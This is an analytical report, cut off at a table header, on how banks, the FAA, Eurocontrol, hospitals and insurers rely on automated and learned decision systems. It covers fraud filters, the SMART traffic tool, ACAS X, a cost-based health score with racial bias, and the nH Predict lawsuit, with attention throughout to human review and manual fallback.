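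Fraud reported by Belgian banks rose by 35% in 2025, to €369 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025*. Belgium plans to limit transfers to €5,000 from early 2027 and to make customers wait four hours for a higher limit. If Belgian losses then fall, the cause may be a fixed rule that needs no AI model.

Javelin estimates that US losses from fraud and scams fell by $9 billion in 2025, to $38 billion. Nearly all of the fall came from scams, where losses dropped by 45% to $10.7 billion. In the same year, Britain's authorised fraud rose by 19%. Banks in both countries use fraud models, so it is hard to see how the models could explain both results. Javelin attributes the fall in scam losses to scammers increasingly stealing information, which they can use for fraud later, instead of money. Companies including Mastercard and TransUnion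 supported its study, and its figures are not official statistics.

A better test would compare similar payments in the same months, with and without the model. A bank could randomly assign some customers to a new model and the rest to the old one, then count confirmed frauds and wrongly stopped payments in both groups a year later. Criminals, campaigns and passcodes would affect both groups alike.

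### Customers whom banks wrongly block

Loss figures cover fraud that gets past the detection threshold, but not honest payments that banks refuse. No official series here counts those refusals, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does publish figures on closed accounts. Its *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) reports that banks ended 453,230 customer relationships in 2024/25 mainly because of financial crime, up from 45,091 in 2016/17.

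A tenfold rise could mean that banks are catching more criminals, that they have become more cautious, or both. The count covers money laundering and other crimes as well as payment fraud, and it doesn't separate justified closures from mistakes. The banks' own records may not explain the rise either, because many firms found discrepancies in their data on the reasons when the FCA looked into refused and closed accounts, according to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*.

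Complaints give a rough idea of how often banks close accounts wrongly. According to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in one year, 44% more than the year before. It decided 36% in the customer's favour, compared with less than 30% in the previous three years. The 36% is not the error rate for all closures. Customers with a good case are more likely to complain, which would make it too high, and a bank can also lose a case because it handled a justified closure badly. Complaints may also miss many wrongful closures, since there was only about one complaint for every hundred relationships that banks end over financial crime, and many wrongly dropped customers may simply open an account elsewhere.

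More recent complaint figures are less specific because they cover all problems with current accounts, not only blocked payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, down from 36,200.

People with little choice of bank may suffer most from mistakes. Basic bank accounts exist for people who cannot get a standard one, yet The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report* says some providers refused up to 35.7% of applications for them in the period the FCA studied in 2023. Across all types of account, the main reasons for refusals and closures were financial crime concerns and inactivity. These figures don't show whether a learned model, a hand-written rule or a member of staff first raised the financial crime concerns.

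### What banks keep private

Banks keep private nearly all the data needed to judge a fraud model, including the model's scores and thresholds, the number of honest payments it stops and the frauds it finds late. Without this data, outsiders cannot calculate the model's sensitivity or positive predictive value, or find out whether it blocks some groups of customers more than others. Banks have a good reason to hide their rules and thresholds, since a thief who knew that a bank reviewed payments above £500 would take £499. But this does not justify withholding last year's count of wrongly stopped payments, which would be of little use to a thief.

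The secrecy also hides how much banks depend on their models, though the British data contain one clue. In 2020, 3.7% of the payments made by victims of authorised fraud went through a branch, where staff might have noticed something odd. By 2025 the share was 1.0%, and 79% went through mobile banking. These figures cover only successful frauds, so they do not show how customers pay in general. But if other payments have moved in the same way, few customers now deal with staff who could take over fraud detection from the software.

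A bank could estimate its dependence on the learned model by running last year's payments through its hand-written rules alone and counting how many of the confirmed frauds the rules would have stopped. If the rules caught 700 of the 800 frauds that the full system stopped, with a similar number of false alerts, the bank could manage without the model for a while, but not if they caught only 100. Outsiders cannot run this test because they have neither the payments nor the rules.

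## Operating records and plans from air traffic management

Most of the automation that keeps aircraft apart follows rules that people wrote. Learned models are being introduced mainly at the planning stage, hours or days before departure. A wrong forecast at that stage wastes time and fuel, but controllers can still correct the result. The operating record is short, and nearly all the figures come from the authorities that run the models.

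### From the schedule to the cockpit

Air traffic management begins with flow management, in which planners compare expected traffic with the capacity of each airport and each sector, a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. As aircraft approach their destination, controllers put them in landing order, often using software that proposes the sequence, and adjust their speeds and paths to space them out.

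Throughout the flight, controllers also keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height. If separation fails, cockpit equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically less than a minute before a possible collision.

An error in one layer creates work for the next. If flow management lets too many aircraft into a sector, controllers can slow them, make them circle or refuse more, but this adds work when they are already busy. Controllers also have less time than planners and see less of the network. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford, quoted in AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling*, said controllers' current tools cover the next 18 minutes. A controller who moves an aircraft out of one conflict may not know whether its new path conflicts with traffic in the next sector.

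### How a forecast becomes a delay

Suppose a sector can take 40 aircraft an hour, one every 90 seconds, but 48 are scheduled to enter it between nine and ten o'clock, one every 75 seconds. Planners can hold flights at their departure airports so that the aircraft enter the sector 90 seconds apart. The first flight leaves on time, each later one waits 15 seconds longer than the one before, and the last waits almost 12 minutes. The delays total 282 minutes, and eight flights enter after ten o'clock.

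How quickly the backlog clears depends on the next hour's traffic. If 30 flights are due, the first 24 wait a combined 150 minutes and the rest are on time. If 40 are due, each waits 12 minutes, and the same delay continues through each following hour that also has 40 flights due.

Planners could instead send every sixth flight around the sector. If the detour takes six minutes, the figures are:

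| Response | Waiting on the ground by 11 o'clock's flights | Extra flying |
|---|---|---|
| Delay departures, 30 flights due in the next hour | 432 minutes | none |
| Delay departures, 40 flights due in the next hour | 762 minutes, with more to come | none |
| Reroute eight flights | 20 minutes | 48 minutes |

Airlines pay for the extra fuel and crew time, and passengers miss connections. Waiting at the gate burns little fuel but affects nearly every flight. Rerouting mainly affects eight flights and can overload the neighbouring sector. If the forecast was wrong and only 40 aircraft would have come, the delays or rerouting were unnecessary. If planners expect 40 and 48 arrive, the controllers have to handle all 48. Planners who restrict traffic more readily will avoid more overloads but impose more needless delays, much as a bank with a lower alert threshold stops more frauds but also more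 honest payments.

A sector can also be overloaded even when its hourly total is acceptable. Bedford described a limit of 19 aircraft in a sector at any one time. If each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross and 40 arrive evenly over an hour, ten are in the sector at once. But if 20 of them arrive within the same 15 minutes, they exceed the limit. Weeks ahead, an airline can move some of those flights earlier, but on the day planners can usually only delay them.

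### What the FAA has bought

On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract worth about $875 million over 12 years for two connected systems. The company had previously made software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. One system, SMART, runs within the other, a larger platform called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). FMDS is to become the backbone of the FAA's national command centre, according to the agency's award announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

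FMDS will use flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate present and future traffic and available capacity. Managers at the command centre will use the system to adjust schedules and routes, including local detours around storms. The FAA says the necessary data are currently in separate systems, so staff often have to consult many screens and spreadsheets.

Some of the planning would happen months ahead. Philip Mann, a consultant who spent 17 years at the FAA, told PhocusWire that the agency would use FMDS forecasts to ask airlines to schedule fewer flights at airports such as Newark during the winter holidays. Passengers might then have less choice of flights but face fewer delays.

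SMART would also change how planners deal with storms. The FAA now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregularly shaped and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. With a better forecast of how a storm will move, planners could keep those gaps open, according to an FAA fact sheet described in NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

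House Democrats have worried that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to generative AI making up facts, but Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes SMART as predictive machine learning. It is more likely to fail by forecasting too much or too little traffic, or by wrongly estimating how much a storm will reduce capacity. Such an error could look plausible to the planner who reviews it.

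### What has started

The plan was cautious at first. On 16 June, six days before the award, an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Important details of what the software would do were still undecided. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that the FAA first planned to use it to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

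Limited operations began around Washington on 21 September, 91 days after the award. Air Space Intelligence had a head start in June because it was one of three companies that had already built simulations of US airspace for the FAA. At the launch, transportation secretary Sean Duffy said, "We slow roll this", and suggested that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

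The FAA extended SMART to the whole country 50 days later. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before nationwide use. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the announcement of the expansion did not answer their questions about testing and training.

SMART covers the whole US but does not direct all of its traffic. Specialists at a centre in Washington send its recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to local managers, who can still decline them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*). Controllers are still responsible for separating aircraft, and FedScoop reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

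The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights before the expansion, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and 30 hours of flying in total. If a minute of flying costs an airline $100, the time saved was worth about $180,000. This would be a poor return on the contract if it continued, but seven weeks of limited use are weak evidence of how SMART will perform over the next 12 years.

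It is also unclear what the FAA compared these flights with. Controllers and dispatchers find shorter routes without SMART too, so some of the 180 flights might have saved time anyway. The FAA presented the 180 reroutes as results from the Washington area, but its best example, which saved 42 minutes, was a flight from Tampa to Dallas, a route nowhere near Washington. Counts of the recommendations that managers rejected and the reroutes that made flights longer would show more about SMART's value than an average saving.

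Bedford has claimed much larger benefits. In CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), he says optimising a month's schedule and removing the extra time that airlines build into it would save about $1 billion. He also says the three companies' simulations represented the airspace "at about a 96% confidence level", but he does not define the figure. If it means that a simulation places 96% of flights correctly, the simulation would misplace 2,200 of the 55,000 flight paths he wants the FAA to analyse. A simulation that reproduces past days well may be less accurate when forecasting a day with unusual storms.

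### Doubts about the rollout

A letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), says that lawmakers had seen no reports on testing and had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation. But officials quoted by Davis say phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the national expansion.

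Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained the specialists at the SMART centre and told controllers little. Controllers do not need to operate SMART, but they handle the traffic that results from its recommendations. If a forecast is wrong, controllers may notice first, so planners need a way to hear from them.

Other lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office to check whether the FAA had measurable standards for SMART's safety, effectiveness and reliability, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. They also questioned the decision to begin in the congested airspace around Washington. A quieter region would have limited the harm from early mistakes, though it would have given SMART less congestion to predict.

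The FAA wants both systems fully in place by the end of 2028. Mann doubts this because the systems need new aircraft tracking, weather detection and fibre-optic lines to reach their full capabilities, and the FAA is replacing all of these at the same time. SMART's early launch does not show that the FAA will meet the deadline, because showing recommendations to a few specialists is much easier than replacing the system that manages the whole country's traffic.

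The airlines' trade association supports the programme. Michael Baiada, a former United Airlines pilot whose company sells operations software to airlines, told PhocusWire that airlines are better placed than the FAA to manage their flights. He has a commercial interest in that view, but airlines know things that may be missing from the FAA's data, such as which late passengers can still catch another flight. If the FAA starts asking for fewer flights at busy airports, each airline will want its competitors to cut theirs first.

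### Learned models in Europe

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic flows across Europe, began using machine-learning models to forecast traffic before SMART existed. In 2023 Razvan Bucuroiu, the head of its airspace capacity division, told a conference that such a model could predict traffic patterns well, even for unscheduled flights. The model learns from earlier years how many extra aircraft a film festival or sporting event brings to nearby airports. The next step, he said, was to predict bottlenecks eight weeks ahead, according to FlightGlobal.

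Eurocontrol's control centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, also uses machine learning in its operational forecasts, including to predict the route an aircraft will fly, which can differ from its flight plan. Better route forecasts help planners judge which sectors will be busy. The right test of these forecasts is whether they predict the number of aircraft entering each sector more accurately than forecasts based on flight plans alone.

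Bucuroiu was describing his own organisation's system when he said it was accurate, and he gave no error rates. Michael McCormick, a former FAA manager quoted by NewsChannel 5, says no other country has a working AI tool like SMART and that Eurocontrol's is still being tested. He may be right about tools that recommend changes to individual flights across a whole country, but not about machine-learning traffic forecasts in general.

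Another Eurocontrol project suggested that Europe could manage with about 200 routing restrictions instead of 14,000 if 1,000 out of 7,000 daily flights changed their timings slightly. These restrictions are standing rules about which routes flights may use. The figures describe a possible network, not gains measured in operation, and airlines would have to accept the new times.

Replacing fixed restrictions with daily optimisation could also create dependence on the software. Fixed restrictions are crude, but they still work when a forecasting model fails. If Europe removed 13,800 of them, planners would need to restore many quickly after a software failure. This scenario is inferred from the study's numbers and has not happened.

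Project Bluebird goes further than any of these planning tools, but it is a research project. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, works on it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The researchers have built a computer replica of UK airspace in which AI agents practise issuing the instructions that controllers give to pilots, and they aim to test such agents alongside live traffic. Success in the replica would show that an agent can solve the simulated conflicts, but not that controllers could safely hand over a sector to it or take the sector back after a failure.

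### Collision avoidance that pilots must obey

The last layer gives software much more authority. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the FAA developed with partners including MIT Lincoln Laboratory to succeed TCAS, which most airliners carry. TCAS follows rules written by experts, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculates in advance.

To build the table, the designers first model how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds, including the chance that a pilot responds late. They assign a very high penalty to a collision and lower penalties to an unnecessary alert or a change of advice. A computer works backwards from the point where the aircraft would be closest and calculates the expected penalty of every possible piece of advice for each combination of factors such as relative height, climb rate and time remaining. In flight, the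 equipment estimates the current situation about once a second, looks up the expected penalties and normally chooses the advice with the lowest, which may be to do nothing.

ACAS X is therefore not a learned model in the usual sense. Engineers can use recorded flights to model how aircraft move, but they choose the penalties for bad outcomes, and a computer calculates the best responses and stores them in a table. The table does not change in service, so engineers can test it in millions of simulated encounters before anyone flies with it. A mistake in the table could still affect many aircraft at once, but aircraft benefit from using compatible systems because one has to climb while the other descends.

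Pilots must follow advice from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although its TCAS advised it to climb. All 71 people on board died. The software formally only advises pilots, but they have too little time to check its advice or ask the controller for a second opinion, so in practice it determines the manoeuvre.

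### False alarms without alert fatigue

Controllers also have software that warns them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Many of its alerts are false. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) tested whether this leads controllers to start ignoring alerts. The study used recorded aircraft tracks around 495 alerts at US en route centres to see which alerts were false and how the controllers had responded.

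About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

This is important evidence against the idea that false alarms always lead people to ignore alerts. They probably didn't have that effect here because controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert at a glance, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis alert may need to examine the patient and wait for tests. Controllers also received a much larger share of true alerts, more than half compared with 12% for the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan.

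The study compared centres that differed in traffic and airspace as well as in false alerts, so it cannot rule out a small effect. It also concerned a conventional warning system and controllers who were actively separating aircraft. Metzger and Parasuraman's simulator experiment suggests that controllers who cope well with false alarms may still overlook a conflict that the software does not flag.

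### Whether better planning uses up spare capacity

A planning tool can shorten delays or let more aircraft fly with the same delays. The second use makes a later failure of the tool more disruptive. Suppose planners can allow 40 aircraft an hour into a sector with the tool's forecasts, but only 36 without them because they need a larger margin for surprises. Losing the tool causes little trouble if airlines schedule 34 flights an hour, but if they schedule 40, four more arrive each hour than planners can allow in. After six hours, 24 aircraft are waiting, and the last faces a delay of about 40 minutes.

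The FAA wants at least some of the extra traffic. Its announcement of the award lists greater airspace capacity among the aims, and its fact sheet says SMART will make room for new airlines, cargo operators and new types of aircraft. Bedford wants controllers to be able to handle "more traffic, not less" with existing resources.

He also wants to remove the extra minutes that airlines add to their schedules to absorb delays. These minutes cost money every day, but a flight with 15 of them could still arrive on time despite the 12-minute delay in the earlier example. The rectangular blocks around storms likewise waste airspace but leave a margin if the storm moves unexpectedly. If a gap closes, a controller has to find a new route at short notice for any aircraft heading for it.

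Using this spare capacity would probably make a manual fallback harder, though this is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been measured. The announcement of the award gives no estimate of how much traffic staff could handle without the new systems. Manual work has already limited traffic after a failure of ordinary software. When the UK's flight-plan system failed in August 2023, staff had to process plans by hand and airlines cancelled large numbers of flights.

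Lower staffing could reduce the margin further. In May 2026 the FAA cut its controller staffing target for 2028 by more than 2,000, to 12,563, citing technology improvements as one reason. Margaret Wallace, a former military controller who teaches at the Florida Institute of Technology, told PhocusWire that the FAA should have waited until the technology was proven. Bedford called criticism of the cut "a complete red herring" and pointed to a rise in hiring, from 2,000 candidates in 2025 to a planned 2,300 in 2027.

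The new target does not require the FAA to dismiss anyone. The controllers' union represents about 14,000 people, including some 3,000 trainees, so about 11,000 are fully trained. If those figures are close to the national total, the FAA still has to add about 1,500 fully trained controllers to reach its lower target. But it no longer plans to add another 2,000, who could have helped when automation failed or relieved colleagues who now work compulsory overtime.

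Better planning can also create spare capacity. Seven airlines cannot all land at LaGuardia at two in the afternoon, and spreading their flights out would reduce the peak without reducing the day's total. Controllers also have fewer conflicts to resolve in the air when some are resolved before departure. If airlines agree to thin their schedules at the busiest times, as Mann expects, planners will have more room when something goes wrong. SMART could make the network easier to run by hand, as long as airlines do not use all the spare capacity for more flights.

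Even then, planners would need to remember how to work without it. At the conference in Hanoi where Bucuroiu spoke, Duarte Afonso of TAP Air Portugal warned that people given enough automation will "no longer be able to revert". He offered no data, but his concern matches Bainbridge's account of how operators lose skills they rarely use.

The FAA could measure this before it retires the old traffic flow system. Bedford says its simulation can replay any day of the past 20 years. One group of planners could work through a stormy day with SMART's forecasts, and another could work through it without them. The difference in how much traffic the two groups could safely plan would show how much spare capacity the FAA needs to keep. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether planners were losing their skills.

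## Audits, enforcement findings and lawsuits over unchecked decisions

FAA managers can turn down SMART's recommendations, but at Bank of America, software refused customers' claims for more than eight months of the Covid-19 pandemic without anyone at the bank investigating them. The most detailed account is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The bank accepted this settlement without a trial and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

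### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 the bank had contracts with 12 states, including California, to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reports a payment she did not authorise, US law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. Until late September 2020, staff might compare the transaction's location with the cardholder's address, check cash machine footage or call her.

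Claims of unauthorised payments surged that summer. Many came from victims of identity theft, but criminals already drawing benefits also filed false claims to get more money, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

From 28 September the bank put these claims through a new automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank concluded that no error had occurred, refused the claim and froze the account. A frozen account could neither pay out money nor receive new benefits, so someone who reported a $200 theft could lose access to their whole income. A fault kept the freezes from taking effect for two months, and the bank then imposed most of them in mid-December.

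The CFPB's findings do not identify the three indicators. They describe an automated filter, a "simple set of flags", rather than a learned model, so the case mainly shows what can happen when an institution lets a system decide alone.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The filter alone then decided the claims of more than 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB counted about 188,000 refusals among people who, by its definition, were wrongly turned down by the filter.

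If each of those claims had taken an hour to investigate, one person working 35 hours a week could have investigated about 1,260 during the 36 weeks the filter ran, and the bank would have needed about 150 investigators. The true number would be higher, because the filter also rejected false claims and because new investigators need training. But even four times as many would be 600 people, at a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets. "Unmanageable" seems to have meant unmanageable with the staff the bank had. Claim volume had outgrown that staff in one summer, and in September fewer than 300 agents, all working for outside vendors, were taking these claims by phone.

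The bank also ran the filter over claims that it had already investigated and paid. It took back the credits on more than 11,000 of them, following the filter over its own investigations. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the cardholder asked.

Some of the reversals may have been right, since a skilled fraudster can fool an investigator. The bank could have estimated how often the filter was wrong, to within about five percentage points, by re-examining a random 400 of the 11,000 claims. This would have taken perhaps 400 hours of work.

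### The way back

A wrong refusal does less harm if the customer can quickly get it reversed, but Bank of America's customers in California mostly could not. To regain access to a frozen account, they generally had to verify their identity with the state's employment agency instead of the bank. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or one call every 30 seconds for each worker in a 40-hour week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank met with the agency dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter.

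Many customers did not know what had happened. The letters refusing their claims did not mention the freeze, and some of the bank's phone agents wrongly said the state had ordered it. Until 18 March 2021, the bank exempted customers from verification through the state only if they complained of hardship through a politician, lawyer, legal aid group or the press, and the complaint reached the bank's executives. People went weeks or months without benefits, and some lost their homes or cars.

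On 8 June 2021, the bank stopped refusing claims based on the filter's result alone. From that date it blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, and it let customers prove their identity to the bank itself. As far as the findings show, the filter was wrong as often as before, but its mistakes were easier to undo.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, fined it $125 million. Together, the fines come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, far more than an hour of an investigator's time would have cost. The CFPB also expected the bank to pay customers hundreds of millions of dollars. It barred the bank from refusing these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter, and told it to assess the risk of future surges.

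A good machine-learning model might have refused fewer honest people. It could also have ranked the claims so that investigators spent their time on the doubtful ones. But anyone it wrongly refused would have faced the same letters, phone queues and state agency.

### A score that measured spending

Bank of America's customers knew something was wrong because their cards stopped working, but a patient whom a hospital's software ranks too low for extra care usually receives no letter and has nothing to appeal.

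Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get additional help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The product reaches 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the audit.

The software used a learned model that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient stand-in for illness because insurers record every bill and sick people's care usually costs more. But cost also depends on whether a patient can get care.

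In a hypothetical example, a white patient and a Black patient are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. The white patient gets all the care she needs, at a cost of $10,000. The Black patient has no clinic nearby and cannot easily take time off work, so she gets only $6,000 of care. If nothing changes, a perfect cost model will predict $10,000 for the white patient and $6,000 for the Black patient. A hospital that offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will therefore help only the white patient.

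The second patient would reach the cut-off only if she were ill enough to need about $13,300 of care, while a white patient with the same score would need only $8,000 of care. This can happen even if the model is not given either patient's race.

Among real patients, too, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score selected for additional help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on how health is measured. The slides compare patients by their number of active chronic conditions, and two people with the same number may not benefit equally from help. But the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

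An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because the model predicted costs accurately, with zero error in the example. To find the problem, the hospital had to compare the scores with something other than costs. A hospital that checks a sepsis score against the diagnoses in its billing codes faces a similar risk if some patients with sepsis are less likely to be diagnosed.

Unlike investigators who start from complaints, Obermeyer and colleagues could examine both the patients selected using the score and those who were not, so they could measure the bias across the whole population.

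The developer later repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test on past records, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The test showed that changing what the model predicts could remove most of the bias without a more sophisticated model, but patients benefit only if their hospital installs the new version and has help to offer them.

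### Appointments and staff

Hospitals increasingly use predictive AI for scheduling, where an accurate prediction can put the burden on people who already have trouble getting care. Suppose a clinic double-books some of its 20-minute appointments to make up for missed ones. A model estimates that one group of patients misses 40% of appointments and another misses 10%. If the clinic double-books two patients from the first group, each one who turns up has a 60% chance of finding the other there. One of them then has to wait, so each patient who turns up has a 30% chance of a 20-minute wait. For two patients from the second group, the chance would be 45%.

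The clinic therefore reduces total waiting by double-booking the patients who miss the most appointments. But all the waiting then falls on those patients, including people who miss appointments because their bus does not come. After enough long waits, some may stop trying to attend, which would fulfill the model's prediction. This example is a calculation, not a result from a real clinic. In practice the predictions would be less accurate, since Epic's model for missed appointments had the lowest average accuracy of the five models in the Northwell review.

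Forecasts of how many nurses a ward needs can fail more visibly. If the forecast is too low, the whole ward is short of nurses, and they will complain before the shift is over, whereas a clinic that double-books the same patients every month may receive no complaints.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Older Americans often go from hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation before returning home. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers these stays if a patient needs skilled care every day. Many people receive their Medicare benefits through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Since July 2019, UnitedHealth, which sells these plans, has used a company called naviHealth to manage care after patients leave hospital. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

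NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long they will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will have and where they will go next. Its database covers about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by an industry critic in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

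In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and that employees who departed from its rigid criteria risked dismissal. They also allege that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, and that the company paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) treats these allegations as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead. The court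 has not found that any of them is true.

The news organisation STAT reported that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to every patient, it would leave staff almost no discretion. If it applied to the average stay across many patients, staff could still extend one patient's stay, provided that others went home earlier than projected.

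UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that only physicians deny cover, after reviewing each case against Medicare's criteria and without relying on the tool. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer cases they cannot approve to about 122 physicians. The coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. The company says they stopped using it in May 2023 for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before admission.

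Even if all this is right, the choice of review dates could matter. Suppose the tool projects 17 days and the coordinator plans a review for day 17. If she had planned it for day 24, the physician might have received the same case a week later. The physician would still make the decision, but the forecast would have influenced its timing. This is a possibility rather than a finding. An insurer has to set review dates somehow, and UnitedHealth says coordinators set them by their own clinical judgement.

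The share of referred cases in which the physicians approved more care would help show whether they were really deciding. So would how often cover ended on the day the tool had projected, compared with similar patients at an insurer that did not use it. The physicians' caseload also matters. If each of the 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays referred two cases a day, each physician would have about 25 a day, or roughly 17 minutes per case in a seven-hour day.

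### What the court will decide

Most of the plaintiffs' claims have failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the question is whether it kept that promise. The court therefore need not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether a given patient should have stayed longer.

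In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much money the company expected to save on care after hospital by buying naviHealth. The court's *Order* (2026) also covers the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators, but excludes the tool's source code, rules and data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about what staff were told to do with the forecasts, but they will not be able to rerun the model to test it.

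The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a serious reason to investigate, but it cannot show how much the software contributed, because UnitedHealth brought in a new company, new reviewers and new software together, and the pandemic began a few months later.

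No court had ruled on the two remaining claims by the autumn of 2026. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and set early December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. In August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want damages for having paid too much for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), Estate of Gene B. Lokken argues that UnitedHealth had known for years that they were seeking these damages.

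### The "90% error rate"

Press and social media reports often give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 denials unreviewed. The error rate would be 0.18% if all of those were correct and 99.98% if all were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

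Official figures on a different decision, whether to approve admission to a nursing facility, are more informative because more patients appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 companies with 86% of Medicare Advantage members in June 2024. PALTmed, a medical association for long-term care, reports in *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) that the companies denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

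Out of 10,000 requests, the companies would have denied 1,200 and later reversed about 205 (17%) of those denials. Some of the reversed denials may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, because a doctor can send more records with an appeal. Still, 17% is a much more useful minimum than 0.18%.

These figures are not evidence about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says had played no part in prior authorisation for over a year by then. Reversal rates also need careful interpretation. Insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials for requests that naviHealth processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, but the rate for the whole group was 95%. Such a high rate across the group suggests a problem with how insurers deny care, whether or not they use a particular piece of software.

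### Who could have stopped it

| | Bank of America's filter | Cost-based score | nH Predict |
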